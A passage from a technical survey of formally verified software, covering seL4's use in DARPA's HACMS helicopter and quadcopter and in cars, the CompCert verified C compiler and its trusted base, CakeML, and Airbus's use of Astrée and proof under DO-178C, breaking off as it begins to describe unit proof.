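A comparison of the system before and after the rebuild can't show how much of the improvement was due to proof, because the rebuild also introduced authentication, memory-safe code, partitions and a new kernel. The test with administrator access comes closer to showing this, since it mainly tested isolation. Even so, an unverified kernel of similar design might also have survived six weeks.

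### Verified and unverified parts

| Part | Quadcopter | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer's kernel | seL4 on 32-bit Arm; C code proved correct | seL4 on an Intel processor; proof of the C code unfinished |
| Flight computer's operating system | eChronos, verified | VxWorks, a commercial system, not verified |
| Critical mission software | Mostly Ivory: memory-safe, but no proof that it does the right thing | Same |
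| Flight control | Ivory | Ivory for following the route; old C code for the inner control loop |
| Camera software | Linux virtual machine, not verified | Same |

Neither the helicopter nor the quadcopter ran a version of seL4 with a complete proof of isolation, although DARPA writes that the attackers on the helicopter were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition". The helicopter's mission computer had an Intel processor, and the only complete proofs of the kernel's code at the time were for Arm. In September 2017, months after the last flight, Rockwell Collins reported that the proof connecting the C code to the design for 64-bit Intel processors still contained open assumptions. The quadcopter had an Arm processor, but it ran the version of the kernel that supports virtual machines, which still has no proof of integrity or confidentiality. The isolation that the attackers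 failed to break therefore depended partly on good design and on code shared with the verified versions of the kernel.

No theorem covered either aircraft as a whole. seL4's developers acknowledge that the link between their proofs and the overall security argument was informal. They had proved a model of the program that sets up the partitions correct, but not its code. Most of the tool that generated the code connecting the components was also unverified. The developers had an upper limit of 1 millisecond on the time a kernel call could take, but only for an older Arm processor that neither aircraft used. The evidence that the new software was fast enough came from flying it, and the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

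Boeing tested one high-assurance component in a simulator instead of in flight. The component determined whether the helicopter was in the air or on its skids, and a wrong result can make the aircraft roll over. Boeing judged that attacking the component in flight near the ground was too risky, even with a pilot on board.

### The DEF CON challenge

In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to try to take it over. The DARPA programme manager told Air Force Magazine that nobody succeeded. Heiser wrote in *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers* (2021) that the kernel had beaten the hackers "comprehensively".

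That claim is too strong, because the result depends on how many people tried, how skilled they were and how long they had, and a convention lasts only a few days. The professional team's six weeks with the source code were probably a harder test.

Failed attacks are weak evidence that a kernel has no bugs. The cache bug described in the previous section was not fixed until July 2026, so it was probably in the quadcopter's kernel during both the HACMS tests and the DEF CON challenge. The attackers may have had no way to trigger it, because the framework the team used to build the system did not normally give components the necessary capabilities. If so, the design protected the aircraft from a bug that the proof had not ruled out and that skilled attackers with the source code had not found.

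### Products

NIO, a Chinese maker of electric cars, first used seL4 in production in the ONVO L60 of 2024 and has since extended it to updated versions of other models. The kernel is part of SkyOS, NIO's own operating system for vehicles. These cars may not be running a verified kernel. Heiser's overview, *seL4*, reports the deployment but not the configuration. The seL4 Foundation calls the mixed-criticality version indispensable for uses such as cars, but that version had no proof of correctness when the L60 came out and now has one only on RISC-V. The multicore version still has none. If NIO uses either of these, the proofs provide only indirect support for its cars, through the design and code that the unproved versions share with the proved ones.

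MEP, a communications company, has built seL4 into SureVoice, which connects aircraft with the ground. Heiser doesn't state the processor or kernel options for this product either, so it is unclear which proofs apply.

Defence users reveal even less. Heiser reports that seL4 is running in "national security systems" but gives no further detail. More is known about projects under development. Collins Aerospace (2025) has completed a first integration of seL4 with RapidEdge, its mission software for autonomous aircraft. Most RapidEdge deployments use a chip with 64-bit Arm cores. seL4's functional and security proofs for that architecture cover only a single core and do not extend to the binary. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) also describes satellite software from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force, a throwable reconnaissance robot, and an early version of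 an operating environment for the US Army's robotic vehicles.

These deployments show that companies can build products on seL4 and are willing to sell them, but they are weak evidence of reliability. Judging reliability would require knowing how many hours the products have run, how often their software has failed, and how many of those failures came from the kernel.

### Why adoption was slow

seL4 has been open source since 2014, and it took another ten years to reach a mass-produced car. The main reason is how little the kernel does: a company that adopts it has to find or write its own device drivers, file system and network code. The company also has to divide its product into components and decide which may communicate, and few engineers have experience of doing this well on seL4. According to Heiser, most successful projects either worked closely with the kernel's creators or hired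 several UNSW graduates.

HACMS is a partial counterexample. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, but the tool developers were their partners in a government programme. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

Regulation has not helped either. A panel at the 2026 summit discussed a deadlock in which regulators won't require formal verification until the tools and workforce mature, and companies won't invest in those until there is a market, which depends on regulators. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, places more blame on the field itself for overpromising and producing tools that are painful to use.

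The European Union is writing a standard for operating systems under its Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027. Early drafts did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would also have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, proposed adding proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as ways to meet the requirements. The drafters have accepted all three, but the standard is not yet final.

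### LionsOS and Kry10

LionsOS, an open-source operating system from UNSW, provides much of what seL4 leaves out. It consists of small modules, each running as a separate program that seL4 isolates from the others. The designer of a device chooses the modules and fixes their connections in advance, so they don't have to manage capabilities directly. Each module does one job in the simplest way that suits the device. For example, a second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines of code. The Linux driver has 4,775 lines, but it probably supports more features, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of LionsOS. Where LionsOS has no driver of its own, it can run an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine, though Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices.

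LionsOS is not yet fully verified. Heiser expects the work to finish in 2027. The developers hope to verify each module separately, mostly with automatic tools, because most modules have fewer than 500 lines and seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. In September 2026 the developers were still moving components from C to Pancake, a language they designed to make such proofs easier.

Drivers are the hardest part, because a proof about a driver needs an exact description of the device, and manufacturers' datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. The UNSW group is trying to avoid this problem by extracting the description from the circuit design of its own open-source chip. That isn't possible for the proprietary hardware used in most products. Galois, the company that developed Ivory, recently verified an existing C driver for an Ethernet device in a deployed system, but it had to rely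 on a device model it had reconstructed from a datasheet.

Kry10 sells an operating system for industrial and other embedded equipment. It supervises programs and restarts those that fail. The company has written a safety manual for customers who need certification. In a typical case, one program runs a machine and another stops it when a person comes too close. The manual explains how to protect the second program from hazards such as corrupted memory and faulty inputs. seL4's isolation provides part of that protection, but the kernel's proofs don't cover the code that supervises and restarts programs, so a certifier would need other evidence that this code works.

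## CompCert: proving that a C compiler preserves meaning

A processor runs the compiler's translation of C code, so if the translation is wrong, the program can fail in ways that a proof about the C code had ruled out. seL4's developers addressed this risk by checking GCC's output. The alternative is to prove the compiler correct once, for every program it compiles. CompCert, first released in March 2008, is a C compiler with such a proof. Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed it at Inria, a French research institute, and engineers now use it for certified aircraft and nuclear equipment.

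Compiler bugs matter less in ordinary software, because testing the compiled program also tests the compiler's work. Leroy argued in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) that they matter more in critical software, because its developers often rely on analysis of the source code, which can't reveal errors the compiler introduces. Many of these developers therefore switched off the compiler's optimisations and reviewed the assembly code by hand. This was expensive and made the programs slow.

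### How often compilers get it wrong

The best-known evidence on compiler bugs comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011). They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. It uses a table of probabilities to choose among the constructs that C's grammar allows at each point. Each program prints a checksum of its global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it was probably wrong, so nobody had to work out the right answer in advance. This method fails if most compilers make the same mistake, but the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

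The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options. If a program depends on either, two correct compilers can give different results. Csmith therefore analyses the code as it generates it, discards unsafe fragments, and adds run-time checks to operations such as signed addition.

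In three years the researchers reported more than 325 new bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, the other major open-source compiler. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to hold up a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, a version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison of two small integers so that 1 was treated as greater than 255. Eleven of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even with optimisation switched off.

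CompCert had bugs too. Version 1.6 miscompiled this line:

```c
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

The expression in brackets is either 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0 because the compiler had treated the comparison as unsigned, and −1 read as an unsigned number is very large. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads C and had no proof at the time. Two more bugs produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432, too large for its 16-bit field. The proof had not ruled this out because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor put no limit on the offset. The instruction did no harm because the assembler, the program that turns assembly code into binary, rejected it.

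Leroy then extended the proof to cover the conversions behind the first group of bugs. Yang and colleagues tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no more cases where it generated wrong code. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs were in the middle of the compiler, where most optimisation takes place, but they found no bugs in that part of CompCert.

CompCert has far fewer optimisations than GCC, which must help it avoid bugs, but simplicity alone does not seem to explain the result. The study also covered TCC, a very simple compiler without a proof, and Yang and colleagues describe it as much buggier than GCC. The six years of testing did not cover floating-point arithmetic, which flight-control software uses heavily, or recursion, unions or function pointers, because Csmith did not generate them.

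### The semantic preservation theorem

CompCert's central theorem is about observable behaviour. According to Leroy (2020), in *The CompCert C verified compiler*, the compiler's manual, this consists of the program's input and output operations in order, together with whether the program stops and whether it stops normally or with an error. Input and output include every access to a volatile variable, the kind that C programmers use to communicate with hardware. The theorem can be put as follows:

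*If the compiler turns a source program S into compiled code C without reporting an error, then whatever C does is either something that S allows or an improvement on it.*

To improve a behaviour means to replace a run-time error with something better defined. If S is safe, meaning that none of its possible executions runs into undefined behaviour, there is nothing to improve, and the theorem becomes

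S safe and Comp(S) = OK(C) ⟹ behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(S)

This is refinement, with the source program S as the specification, so any requirement proved for all behaviours of S also holds for all behaviours of the compiled code C.

The theorem uses a subset sign because C leaves some choices open. In an expression such as f() + g(), the compiler may call either function first, and the order matters if both print something. The compiler may also reject a program, for example one with more than 4 gigabytes of local variables in a single function. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so testing is needed to check whether CompCert accepts the programs people need.

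For any single application, it would have been enough to prove a weaker theorem, that the compiled code meets the application's specification. In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) gives the example of a program that must print a prime number. If the source program prints 7, compiled code that prints 11 still meets the specification. Leroy explains that the compiler's proof would then depend on the application's specification and might need to be redone whenever the specification changed.

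Observable behaviour excludes running time and memory use. CompCert could make a control loop miss its deadline without violating the theorem, so engineers have to verify timing separately on the compiled code. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, so it does not rule out stack overflow.

### What the programmer still has to show

The condition that S is safe substantially limits the theorem, which guarantees nothing about a program after its first undefined operation. *Structure of CompCert*, from AbsInt, the company that sells the compiler, gives the example of a program that writes to t[2] when the array t has only two elements, t[0] and t[1]. C leaves the effect undefined. The write might land in unused memory and do nothing. It might overwrite the function's return address, so that the processor jumps somewhere arbitrary. Or CompCert might delete the write because the program never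 reads the array. All three outcomes are consistent with the theorem.

Besson, Blazy and Wilke point out that no algorithm can decide for every C program whether it is free of undefined behaviour, and therefore whether the theorem applies to it. It is often possible to find out for a particular program. AbsInt sells an abstract interpreter, Astrée, that can be used for this, and safety-critical code is easier to analyse than most because it usually avoids recursion and dynamic memory allocation. CompCert also comes with an interpreter that runs a program according to the compiler's formal model of C and reports many kinds of undefined behaviour. This is a testing tool, since it examines particular runs, but it is useful because programmers break C's rules without knowing it. In *CompCert gets a safe interpreter mode*, Cuoq (2011) recalls a memory-copying function, advertised as portable,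 that began by moving a pointer back by one. That step was already undefined if the pointer was at the start of its block.

The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, but in CompCert's model the result wraps around. The theorem therefore applies to next_command, the function from the first section that clamps a control command, even when its sum overflows. In the example with the faulty sensor, the source program in CompCert's model returns −1,000, the wrong limit. Because semantic preservation also applies to bugs, the compiled program is guaranteed to return the same value.

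### From C to assembly in small steps

The verified part of CompCert translates C to assembly in 15 passes, using eight intermediate languages, each a little closer to assembly than the one before.

| Language | What the passes leading to it do |
|---|---|
| Clight | Fix the order of evaluation and move side effects out of expressions |
| C#minor | Replace operators that depend on types, such as +, with separate ones for integers, pointers and floating-point numbers; simplify loops |
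| Cminor | Work out which local variables need a place in memory |
| CminorSel | Select operations that the processor offers |
| RTL | Turn each function into a graph of simple instructions that use an unlimited supply of temporary variables |
| LTL | Assign each temporary variable to a register or a slot on the stack |
| Linear | Arrange the graph as a list of instructions with jumps |
| Mach | Lay out each function's stack frame, the memory it uses while it runs |
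| Asm | Produce the processor's own instructions |

Most optimisations work on RTL. They include constant propagation, which computes at compile time values that don't depend on the program's input, and dead-code elimination, which removes computations whose results are never used.

Each pass has its own proof of semantic preservation, and together these proofs imply the theorem for the whole chain. Leroy's team deliberately kept the passes small. Leroy reports that even some passes that optimise nothing were surprisingly tricky to prove correct, although textbooks treat many translations between intermediate languages as obvious.

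### A simulation proof for a three-line program

The proof of a pass is usually a forward simulation. It defines a relation s ~ c between states s of the program before the pass and states c of the program after it, and establishes three properties. First, the two starting states are related. Second, if s ~ c and the original program takes a step from s to s′, the transformed program can take a step from c to some c′ with the same input or output, and s′ ~ c′. Third, if s ~ c and the original program has finished in s, the transformed program has finished in c with the same result. By induction, the transformed program reproduces the whole execution of the original.

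Dead-code removal is a good example. Take a function of two integers, a and b:

```c
int t = a / b;
int u = a + 1;
return u;
```

The program never reads t, so the compiler can replace line 1 with an instruction that does nothing. To find such lines, the compiler works backwards and computes which variables are live at each point, meaning that the program may still read their current values. Before line 3, only u is live. Line 2 sets u and reads a, so before line 2 only a is live. Line 1 sets t, which is not live afterwards, so the line is dead. Only a is live before line 1 as well.

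Now define the relation. Two states are related if the programs are at the same line, their memory is the same, and they agree on every live variable. With a = 10 and b = 2:

| Point | Live | Original program | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before line 1 | a | a = 10, b = 2 | a = 10, b = 2 |
| Before line 2 | a | a = 10, b = 2, t = 5 | a = 10, b = 2 |
| Before line 3 | u | a = 10, b = 2, t = 5, u = 11 | a = 10, b = 2, u = 11 |

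The proof has to work for all values. At line 1 the original program changes only t, which isn't live afterwards, so a still has the same value in both programs. At line 2 both compute a + 1, so u has the same value in both. At line 3 both return u. CompCert's proof makes the same argument for each kind of RTL instruction instead of each line of one program, so it covers every program.

If b is 0, the original program fails at line 1, while the new one returns a + 1. The theorem allows this kind of improvement, and the proof still holds because the simulation only has to match steps that the original program can take, which don't include dividing by zero.

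It may seem odd that the simulation starts from the source program, when the theorem is about everything the compiled code might do. The refinement proofs in the first section went the other way. Starting from the source is easier, and it is enough because assembly code is deterministic: for given inputs, it can behave in only one way. If a safe source program has behaviour B, the simulation shows that the compiled code has behaviour B as well, and since it has only one, it can't do anything else. (C itself isn't deterministic, but the compiler settles the order of evaluation early on.)

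The original program sometimes takes a step that the new one doesn't, for example when a later pass deletes the instruction that does nothing. If the proof always allowed the new program to take no step, it would also accept a wrong translation. Suppose the original program loops forever without any output and the translation gets stuck at once. The proof would then match every step of the loop with no step at all. To exclude this, Leroy requires a quantity that decreases each time the new program takes no step and cannot decrease forever, which is also how one proves that a loop ends.

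### Checking register allocation instead of proving it

An RTL program can use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few registers. Register allocation determines which variables share a register. Two variables that are live at the same time generally need different registers, so allocation amounts to colouring a graph in which each variable is a node, an edge joins any two variables that conflict, and the colours are registers and stack slots.

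Good colourings are hard to find, and the algorithms that find them are difficult to prove correct, but checking a colouring is easy. The version of CompCert that Leroy described in 2009 therefore ran an unproved colouring program and passed its result to a small checker that Leroy's team had proved correct. The checker tested that conflicting variables had different colours and that each variable had the right kind of register for its type. If either test failed, compilation stopped with an error. A bug in the colouring program could thus prevent CompCert from compiling a program or make the compiled code slower, but it could not produce wrong code.

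In the three-line program, variables a and u are never live at the same time, so they can share a register. The register holds 10, then 11, and the function correctly returns 11. If the last line returned u + a instead, both variables would be live before line 3. Putting them in one register would then make the function return 11 + 11 = 22 instead of 21, but the checker would reject that allocation.

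This is translation validation, as in seL4's binary verification, except that here the validator is itself proved correct. An unproved program combined with a proved checker gives as strong a guarantee as a proved program. CompCert has since relied more on this technique. Version 2.0, in June 2013, introduced a new register allocator whose result is checked afterwards.

### Size, effort and speed

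In 2009 the development had 42,000 lines of Rocq and had taken about three person-years. The compiler itself made up 14 percent of the lines, the language definitions 10 percent, and the proofs 76 percent, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. AbsInt later gave figures of 100,000 lines and six person-years.

That is less than the 11 person-years for seL4's two refinement proofs, partly because Leroy's team wrote the verified passes directly in Rocq, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. They could reason about the compiler's functions as mathematical objects and did not have to prove that a separate C implementation matched a design. seL4's developers could not do this because a kernel has to be fast and manage its own memory.

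In Leroy's 2009 tests on a PowerPC processor, CompCert's code was on average 7 percent slower than GCC 4.0.1's at GCC's first level of optimisation and 12 percent slower at the second, but more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. CompCert's current manual reports nearly the same results against GCC 11 on a 64-bit Arm processor, with CompCert's code about 10 percent slower than GCC's at the first level and generally twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. The slowdown is greater for programs that do a lot of matrix arithmetic, because CompCert has no loop optimisations.

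CompCert would produce noticeably slower code for a company that would otherwise have used GCC at full optimisation, but a company that had turned optimisation off for safety would get faster code and a better guarantee that it preserves the meaning of the source.

### What CompCert's users still have to trust

About 90 percent of the compiler's algorithms have proofs, according to the manual. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything else that could lead to wrong code and looked up the bugs people had found.

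A separate program, the preprocessor, first inserts files into the C text and expands abbreviations. CompCert then parses and simplifies the result. The parser has had a proof since 2014 and the type checker since 2015, but most of the steps around them have none. Monniaux and Boulmé report a bug in these unproved steps that made the compiler confuse two arrays of the same name and reserve three bytes instead of four for a third array. A program that relied on the fourth byte would have written past the end of the array.

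CompCert's verified passes finally produce a data structure that describes the assembly program. Unverified code then expands some of its instructions into several real ones and prints the result as text. An ordinary assembler translates the text into machine code, and an ordinary linker joins separately compiled pieces into an executable file. For some processors, AbsInt sells a tool, Valex, that compares the executable with CompCert's data structure. Valex can't detect errors in the model of the processor.

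Most of the bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé list were in the code that expands and prints instructions. On four kinds of processor, CompCert could silently generate wrong code for a built-in memory-copying operation if its registers overlapped in a certain way. CompCert also uses this operation to copy C structures, so programmers could depend on it without knowing. The compiler also printed the operands of a rare multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. These are ordinary mistakes, and Monniaux and Boulmé think systematic testing of each case would have caught them.

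The theorem is about C and the processor as CompCert's developers have modelled them in Rocq. In several cases, the description of an instruction left out a register that the instruction overwrites. This apparently caused no wrong code, because the compiler never kept anything important in those registers. But somebody could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct, and still ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code. The model also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds, so a proved optimisation could in principle delete a program's check for running out of memory, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

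The model of C matters when combining CompCert with another proof. Heiser's team could not be certain that CompCert and the seL4 kernel's Isabelle proofs assumed the same meaning for C, which he gave as a reason to validate GCC's output instead. The theorem also does not cover programs that mix CompCert's code with another compiler's. For example, one compiler may assume that the unused upper half of a 64-bit register contains zeros, while the other leaves arbitrary bits there. A call between their code can then go wrong even though each compiler is correct by its own conventions.

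Finally, the verified passes have to be turned into a working compiler. Rocq translates them into OCaml, another programming language, in a step known as extraction, and the OCaml compiler turns the result into a program. An error in extraction, the OCaml compiler or Rocq itself could undermine the theorem. Researchers have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq. To do damage, such a bug would have to make Rocq accidentally accept a false proof about CompCert, and the resulting fault would have to be so rare that tests missed it. Monniaux and Boulmé consider this highly unlikely and know of no case in which extraction made CompCert miscompile a program.

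They found no bugs in the verified parts. They also remark that academics devote much effort to removing extraction and Rocq's axioms from the trusted base, though nobody has found a bug in either that affected CompCert, and less to printing instructions, where most of the bugs were. Users can reduce the risk by staying within the proved part. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) reports that the developers of TELEPERM XS, a control platform for nuclear plants, strictly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions.

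### CakeML

CakeML is a verified compiler with a smaller trusted base than CompCert. Its proof extends to machine code, so it covers the instruction encoding that CompCert leaves to an assembler. Its developers also ran the compiler on its own source code inside the HOL4 proof assistant. The theorem therefore applies to the compiler's own binary, and users don't have to trust extraction or an OCaml compiler.

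Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that generating code directly from the proof assistant is clearly safer. Many people use OCaml's compiler every day and run into its errors, but only a few projects use a special-purpose code generator. Processor models are easy to get wrong in either approach. CakeML had a problem with the size of numbers in instructions on one processor, similar to the one Csmith found in CompCert.

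CakeML is rarely an alternative to CompCert for safety-critical software, because it compiles a different language. That language is functional, based on Standard ML, with automatic memory management, and is well suited to programs such as proof checkers. Flight-control software is mostly written in C, and its developers would have to rewrite it to use CakeML.

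## Airbus: replacing some tests with proof in avionics software

Airbus has used proof on airliner software since the early 2000s, but it has not proved any flight control system correct as a whole. The main result for the flight control code is only that it has no run-time errors. Astrée, an analyser from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, proved this in 2003 for the A340's primary flight control software. Airbus applied Astrée to the A380's flight control software shortly before that aircraft's first flight in 2005.

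Airbus has also proved that code meets its requirements, but only for individual C functions in parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Moy and Ledinot do not name the programs. The modules in a benchmark described in *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson and Souyris, 2017) have names such as driver_dsi and test_sdram_unitaire, which suggest device drivers and hardware self-tests rather than the calculations that move the control surfaces. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues wrote in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009) that industry had no cost-effective way to verify a whole avionics program in C against its requirements.

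### DO-178C and its supplement on proof

Aviation authorities certify airliner software under a standard called DO-178C. It gives each program a level that depends on what a failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). At Airbus, according to *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018), the software for fly-by-wire, warnings and communication is usually at levels A to C, and maintenance software at D or E. (In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.)

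Engineers break the program's high-level requirements down into low-level requirements, which at Airbus specify what each C function must do. Programmers then write the source code, and a compiler turns it into an executable. Engineers must check the result of each step against the previous one and test the executable against both sets of requirements. Brahmi and colleagues put verification at about 70 percent of the cost of developing Airbus's avionics software, and rising.

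Airbus turned to proof mainly because of this cost, not because testing was missing fatal bugs. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that since the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, came out in 1992, nobody had died because software failed to implement its requirements.

DO-178B gave no guidance on formal methods, so Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept proofs in place of tests. DO-178C followed in December 2011 with a supplement, DO-333, that explains how proof can replace some tests (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software*, 2012). The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer must also show that the property holds for the executable.

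The proof tool needs tool qualification, through which a regulator accepts its output without separate checking. For Airbus's first tools, this meant running them on representative cases and comparing the results with the correct answers. Confidence in these proofs therefore depends partly on tests of the tool, whereas seL4's proof depends on a small proof checker.

### What replaces test coverage

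Testers measure coverage to find gaps in their tests, gaps in the requirements, and code that no requirement calls for. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Measuring coverage this way makes no sense for a proof, which covers every input, but some of the same gaps can still occur. DO-333 replaces coverage with four activities, which Moy and Ledinot call cover, complete, dataflow and extraneous. The next_command function from the first section shows the purpose of each.

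*Cover* means that every requirement has a proof and every assumption has a justification. For next_command, the justification would have to show that every caller ensures lo ≤ hi.

*Complete* means that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. Q1 to Q3 pass this check, because exactly one of them applies to any sum when lo ≤ hi. A tool can find gaps and overlaps of this kind, but not a requirement that everybody forgot. Airbus's engineers also check by hand that each contract gives a value for every output, which rules out contracts that only restrict an output to a range.

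*Dataflow* means that the code has no unintended connections between inputs and outputs. A version of next_command that also overwrote the aircraft's stored altitude would still satisfy Q1 to Q3, because they constrain only r. To rule this out, a tool works out which data the code reads and writes, and engineers compare the result with the design.

*Extraneous* code is code that no requirement accounts for. Testers notice it because their tests never execute it. A proof cannot reveal unreachable code, because any postcondition holds for code that never runs. DO-333 requires people to look for extraneous code by review or another non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that a formal tool precise enough to be practical would miss some of it, and DO-178C does not allow unsound tools.

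### How Astrée analyses a control loop

Flight control programs have a regular structure, partly because another program generates most of their code from control engineers' diagrams. Each flight control program is one endless loop. On each pass, perhaps every 10 milliseconds, it reads the sensors, computes new outputs, sends them, and waits for the next clock tick.

The user tells Astrée the range of each sensor input and how long the system can run without a restart. For each point in the program, Astrée computes a set that contains every state the program can reach there, and usually some that it can't. It then checks whether any operation could fail in one of those states. If none can, the program has no run-time errors.

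A flight may involve millions of passes through the loop, too many to follow one by one. Astrée instead looks for a range that contains the starting value and that a pass never leaves. Suppose the loop contains

x = 0.9x + 35

and x starts at 0. Astrée tries larger and larger ranges from a fixed list. If it tries −1,000 to 1,000, the new x lies between −865 and 935, which is inside the range. By induction, x stays between −1,000 and 1,000 forever, so it can't overflow.

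### A false alarm in a digital filter

Control software is full of digital filters, which smooth signals. A common type combines the last two outputs with a new input:

new x = 1.5x − 0.7y + t

Here x is the last output, y is the one before it, and t depends on the input. Suppose that x and y start at 0 and t always lies between −1 and 1. An analysis that knows only the range of each variable gets the bounds in the middle column:

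| Pass | Largest x according to ranges | Largest x actually possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.45 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 21.2 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 508 | 7.8 |

After about 140 passes, the computed bound exceeds the largest number that fits in a 32-bit floating-point variable. Trying larger ranges doesn't help, because if x and y lie between −M and M, the new x could be as large as 1.5M + 0.7M + 1 = 2.2M + 1, which is always more than M. The analysis therefore warns of an overflow, and often of others where the program uses x.

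These are false alarms, since x never exceeds about 9.3. The bound of 2.2M + 1 comes from taking x to be M and y to be −M on every pass. But y is the previous value of x, and the filter can't keep swinging between extremes. Separate ranges for x and y do not record this connection.

Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, solved the problem by replacing the two ranges with an ellipse. For this filter, the quantity to track is

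q = x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y²

Substituting the new values of x and y shows that when t is 0, each pass multiplies q by exactly 0.7. The square root of q behaves like a distance, and adding t can increase it by at most the size of t. Therefore

√(new q) ≤ √0.7 × √q + 1 ≈ 0.837√q + 1

If √q is at most 6.13, the right-hand side is too, so the filter's state never leaves the ellipse √q ≤ 6.13. The largest x on that ellipse is less than 13.9. This bound is still an overestimate, but it rules out an overflow, so the alarm disappears.

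The same argument works for any filter of the form ax − by + t where b is between 0 and 1 and a² is less than 4b. Astrée also enlarges the ellipse slightly to allow for rounding errors. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* has an example with the same coefficients, 1.5 and 0.7, but larger inputs. Astrée computes that the filter's output stays between −1327.05 and 1327.05.

### From 1,200 alarms to none

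Blanchet and colleagues estimated that if 5 percent of operations in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, investigating them would take several person-years. According to École Normale Supérieure, general-purpose analysers typically give false alarms for 10 to 20 percent of a program's basic operations.

Blanchet and colleagues developed Astrée on a 132,000-line control program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they assumed that all alarms about it were false. Their previous analyser gave 1,200 alarms. They traced a few to their causes, improved the analysis, and ran it again. One improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because one imprecise value affects everything computed from it. By June 2003 they had 11 alarms left, and only 3 on some versions of the program. In November, Astrée analysed the A340's primary flight control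 software, also 132,000 lines, in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC, with no false alarms.

The ellipse was one of several improvements. Another dealt with counters that go up when an external event occurs. Tracking ranges alone can't rule out that such a counter will eventually overflow. But the counter goes up at most once per clock tick, and the user specifies how long the system can run, so Astrée can limit the counter's value by comparing it with the clock. The proof therefore holds only if the system runs no longer than the user specified.

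*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas, 2007) tested whether Airbus's own engineers could get the same results with Astrée, using a control program of about 200,000 lines. The first run gave 467 alarms, and adjusting Astrée's general settings reduced them to 327. Many of those came from a function that interpolates between entries in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée had merged all positions in the table and concluded that the difference could be zero. The engineers added an instruction to analyse each position separately, which left 11 alarms.

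One of the 11 alarms was genuine. The program added two constants and stored the sum, 3,090,427,953, in an int, which is too small to hold it. Under the C standard, the result depends on the compiler, and most compilers produce what the programmer probably wanted. The engineers eventually removed all the false alarms.

Removing most of the alarms isn't enough, because one alarm can hide another. If a program computes 1/X on two successive lines and X may be zero, Astrée warns only about the first line. It analyses the second as if the program had already stopped when X was zero. An engineer who wrongly dismissed the first alarm would therefore get no warning of the second error.

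Later programs were larger. The A380's primary flight control software has a million lines, according to Cousot (2007). *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that Astrée's developers had removed all false alarms on a family of Airbus control programs of up to a million lines.

The results are much weaker for other cockpit software, whose threads run concurrently and can interrupt one another. In *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis*, Miné and Delmas (2015) tested an extended version of Astrée on a level C program with 15 threads and 2.1 million lines. It gave 1,095 alarms, down from more than 12,000 in early experiments. When Airbus engineers analysed two versions of a similar program, they got 8,573 and 10,735 alarms. More than 99 percent of the lines had no alarm, but with thousands of alarms unresolved, the analysis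 doesn't prove that the programs have no run-time errors.

Astrée did not replace any of the checks that certification requires, even for flight control, at least at first. In 2015 Airbus was using it before certification, on level A programs of up to 650,000 lines, and planned to claim credit for it later. Brahmi and colleagues still described its use this way in 2018.

### Unit proof

Unit proof is Airbus's name for proving a single C function against its formal requirements in place of testing it. Unit tests take a lot of work because engineers derive every input and expected output by hand from an informal description, and colleagues then review what they have done. Airbus began to use unit proof in 2002, with a tool called Caveat from CEA, the institute behind Frama-C. It involves these steps:

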